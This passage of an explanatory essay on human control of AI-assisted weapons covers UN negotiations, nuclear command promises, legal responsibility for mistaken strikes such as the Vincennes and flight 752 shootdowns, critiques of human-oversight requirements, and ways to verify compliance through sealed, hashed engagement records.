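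Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict, regretted the November outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward.

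A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might refuse to join a strict one. Yet waiting for those countries to agree would give each of them a veto. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines avoided this by negotiating it outside the UN forum and adopting it without the United States, Russia and China. The treaty made mines harder to defend politically, but it could not force the countries that stayed out to give them up. Compliance would also be much harder to check for a software setting than for mines, which inspectors can find and count.

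### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy had gone further in 2022, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or stop using them.

The word "informing" matters because a president who orders a launch after an AI system falsely reports an attack would still satisfy a promise that covers only the decision. In June 1980, a faulty chip put hundreds of false missiles on the screens of people who kept full control over the decision. The Senate committee's ban also covers only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear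 targets.

The UN General Assembly has been more willing than the nuclear powers to ask for more. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia was one of the three opponents. A year later a majority supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and the states that would have to change their warning centres were among those that voted no.

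### Honest mistakes and the duty to doubt

Once a mistaken strike has happened, the law treats the person who approved it, the commander and the state differently.

Most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact clears the accused if it means they lacked the required state of mind. Someone who sincerely believed that a school was a barracks did not intend to attack a school. Courts also judge decisions by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly expected a Soviet advance that never came.

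Suppose three reviewers approve a strike on the same school. The first checks the database and a recent image, and both suggest a military site. The second knows that the database is often out of date but approves without checking anything else. The third sees children in the playground. The first has made an honest mistake, and the third may have committed a war crime. The second is harder to classify because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's rules generally require more than recklessness.

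A person who approves what they cannot understand is like the first reviewer if they cannot know that anything is missing, and like the second if they realise that they cannot tell. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a school is not in military use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. Under such a rule, being unable to tell what a target is counts as a reason to refuse the strike, so it is a poor excuse for having approved one.

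A reviewer with three minutes may have met the duty to take feasible precautions by doing everything feasible in that time, but someone at headquarters decided to process 5,000 targets that day. A short deadline limits what can legally be expected when an incoming enemy missile forces it, but a commander's choice to impose one should itself be open to legal scrutiny.

### What a commander and a state answer for

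Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew of the crimes, or in some circumstances should have known, and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is poorly suited to cases where a reviewer carelessly misreads a screen. If the mistake was honest, there may be no crime to prevent, so the commander may also escape criminal responsibility.

A commander's own decisions might still support a charge of dereliction of duty, a military offence that can rest on negligence. Such decisions include switching a battery to automatic beside a civil corridor, ignoring a report that friendly aircraft are not answering the coded signal, and setting a daily quota that rules out proper checks. A useful record would therefore include who chose the mode and the pace, and what test results that person had seen.

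A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders and whether or not any individual is found guilty. A party to a conflict that breaks the law must pay compensation if the case demands it. Finding a court to hear the claim is difficult, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts often refuse to judge combat decisions.

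The UN draft affirms that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability. The first principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle whether the programmer, the database manager, the commander or the reviewer should answer for a strike to which all four contributed.

### After the *Vincennes*

The American government disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655. The captain of the ship that shot it down later received the Legion of Merit for his entire command, which many Iranians saw as an insult.

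Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims because American law shields the government from suits over combat activities. The court extended that protection to the manufacturers. Families who believed the display had contributed to the deaths therefore never had a trial on whether its design was defective.

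Iran took its own case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the other victims. It expressed deep regret without accepting legal liability. The families received money eight years after the shooting, but no court had ruled on whether the captain's mistake was reasonable or whether the ship's arrangements were adequate.

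### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame even when they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

If the strike is a mistake, the supervisor of track 0417 could easily be blamed for it. The battery fires unless the supervisor presses the halt key, and the display shows a label for the track but not the reason for it. The log records only that the supervisor did not press the key. An inquiry that relied on the log alone would find "operator error" and leave the display unchanged.

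The aftermath of flight 752 partly fits Elish's idea. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to much shorter terms. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial because it spared senior officials, including those who had left the airspace open. But the unit had fired without the required permission, so its commander was not simply a scapegoat, even if senior officials were more at fault.

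The *Vincennes* case does not fit the pattern of blame falling on the nearest person, since the captain took little of the formal blame. Whether blame falls on that person or on nobody, the organisation has less reason to change the system. One safeguard is to require every inquiry to establish both who approved the attack and whether a well-trained person at that screen would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the operator will not prevent another airliner from being shot down.

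### Whether a required person lends false legitimacy

Some critics think laws requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify faulty software. Applied to weapons, the argument is that governments can justify using a targeting program too unreliable to act alone because an officer clicks "approve", even if the officer catches almost none of its errors.

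The argument is strong against rules that require only a person's presence. A law requiring human approval would permit both reviewers in the earlier example, though 5.8% of A's approvals are wrong and 10% of B's are. A law allowing at most 6% of approvals to be wrong would permit only A, and would force the headquarters to improve the software, the checks or both.

The argument is weaker as a case for removing the person. Officers recognised that the attack warning of November 1979 was false, and people aboard the *Sides* recognised an airliner that another ship was about to shoot down. Removing people would remove these chances to catch a mistake. It might also make a government more careful about the software, since it could no longer blame a reviewer, but that is a hopeful guess about governments under pressure in a war.

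Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. A weapons law could similarly count human review as a safeguard only to the extent that tests show reviewers catch errors. If B's catch rate is no better than chance, the software would have to meet the same standard as software with no human review.

### How anyone could check compliance

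A foreign inspector can count missile launchers but cannot see from outside whether a person approves each shot. A Patriot launcher looks the same in semi-automatic and automatic mode, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Turkey has insisted that the UN report not require states to share source code or training data, and other weapons producers are likely to take the same position.

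This is a serious problem for arms control. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that limits matter only with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating, and that unilateral restraint could leave American forces slower and more exposed. This argument is strongest for rules that add seconds to missile defence. Other rules would slow forces little or not at all. Showing the reason for a label, recording who approved a target and planting errors in training would improve an army's decisions whether or not its enemy did the same. Much of the law of armed conflict also binds states without any inspection system, and armies have their own reasons to avoid shooting down their own aircraft.

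Some violations would leave evidence. If a battery regularly fired two seconds after a target appeared, nobody could have sent a radio warning and waited for an answer. Dividing a campaign's published strike count by a plausible number of reviewers can show that they had too many strikes to review carefully, though a low count would not prove that careful review took place.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more direct method in 2013. For every engagement, the armed force would keep a sealed record of the sensor data, the operator's identity and the order to fire. It would then give outsiders a hash, which is a short code calculated from the record. Any change to the record would produce a different code. Years later, an inquiry could ask for one record and calculate the code again. If the codes matched, the inquiry would know that the record had not been altered since the hash was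 handed over, and the state would not have had to reveal any other records.

A hash cannot show that the record was truthful when it was made, and a state could omit an embarrassing engagement. Inspectors would need to compare the records with known strikes, wreckage and witness accounts. Even an authentic record would show only that a person had approved the shot, what was on the screen and how long it was there. Inspectors would also need the post's results from tests with planted errors to find out whether people there could recognise a wrong target. A national auditor or a committee of legislators with security clearance is much more likely to get those results than a rival government is.
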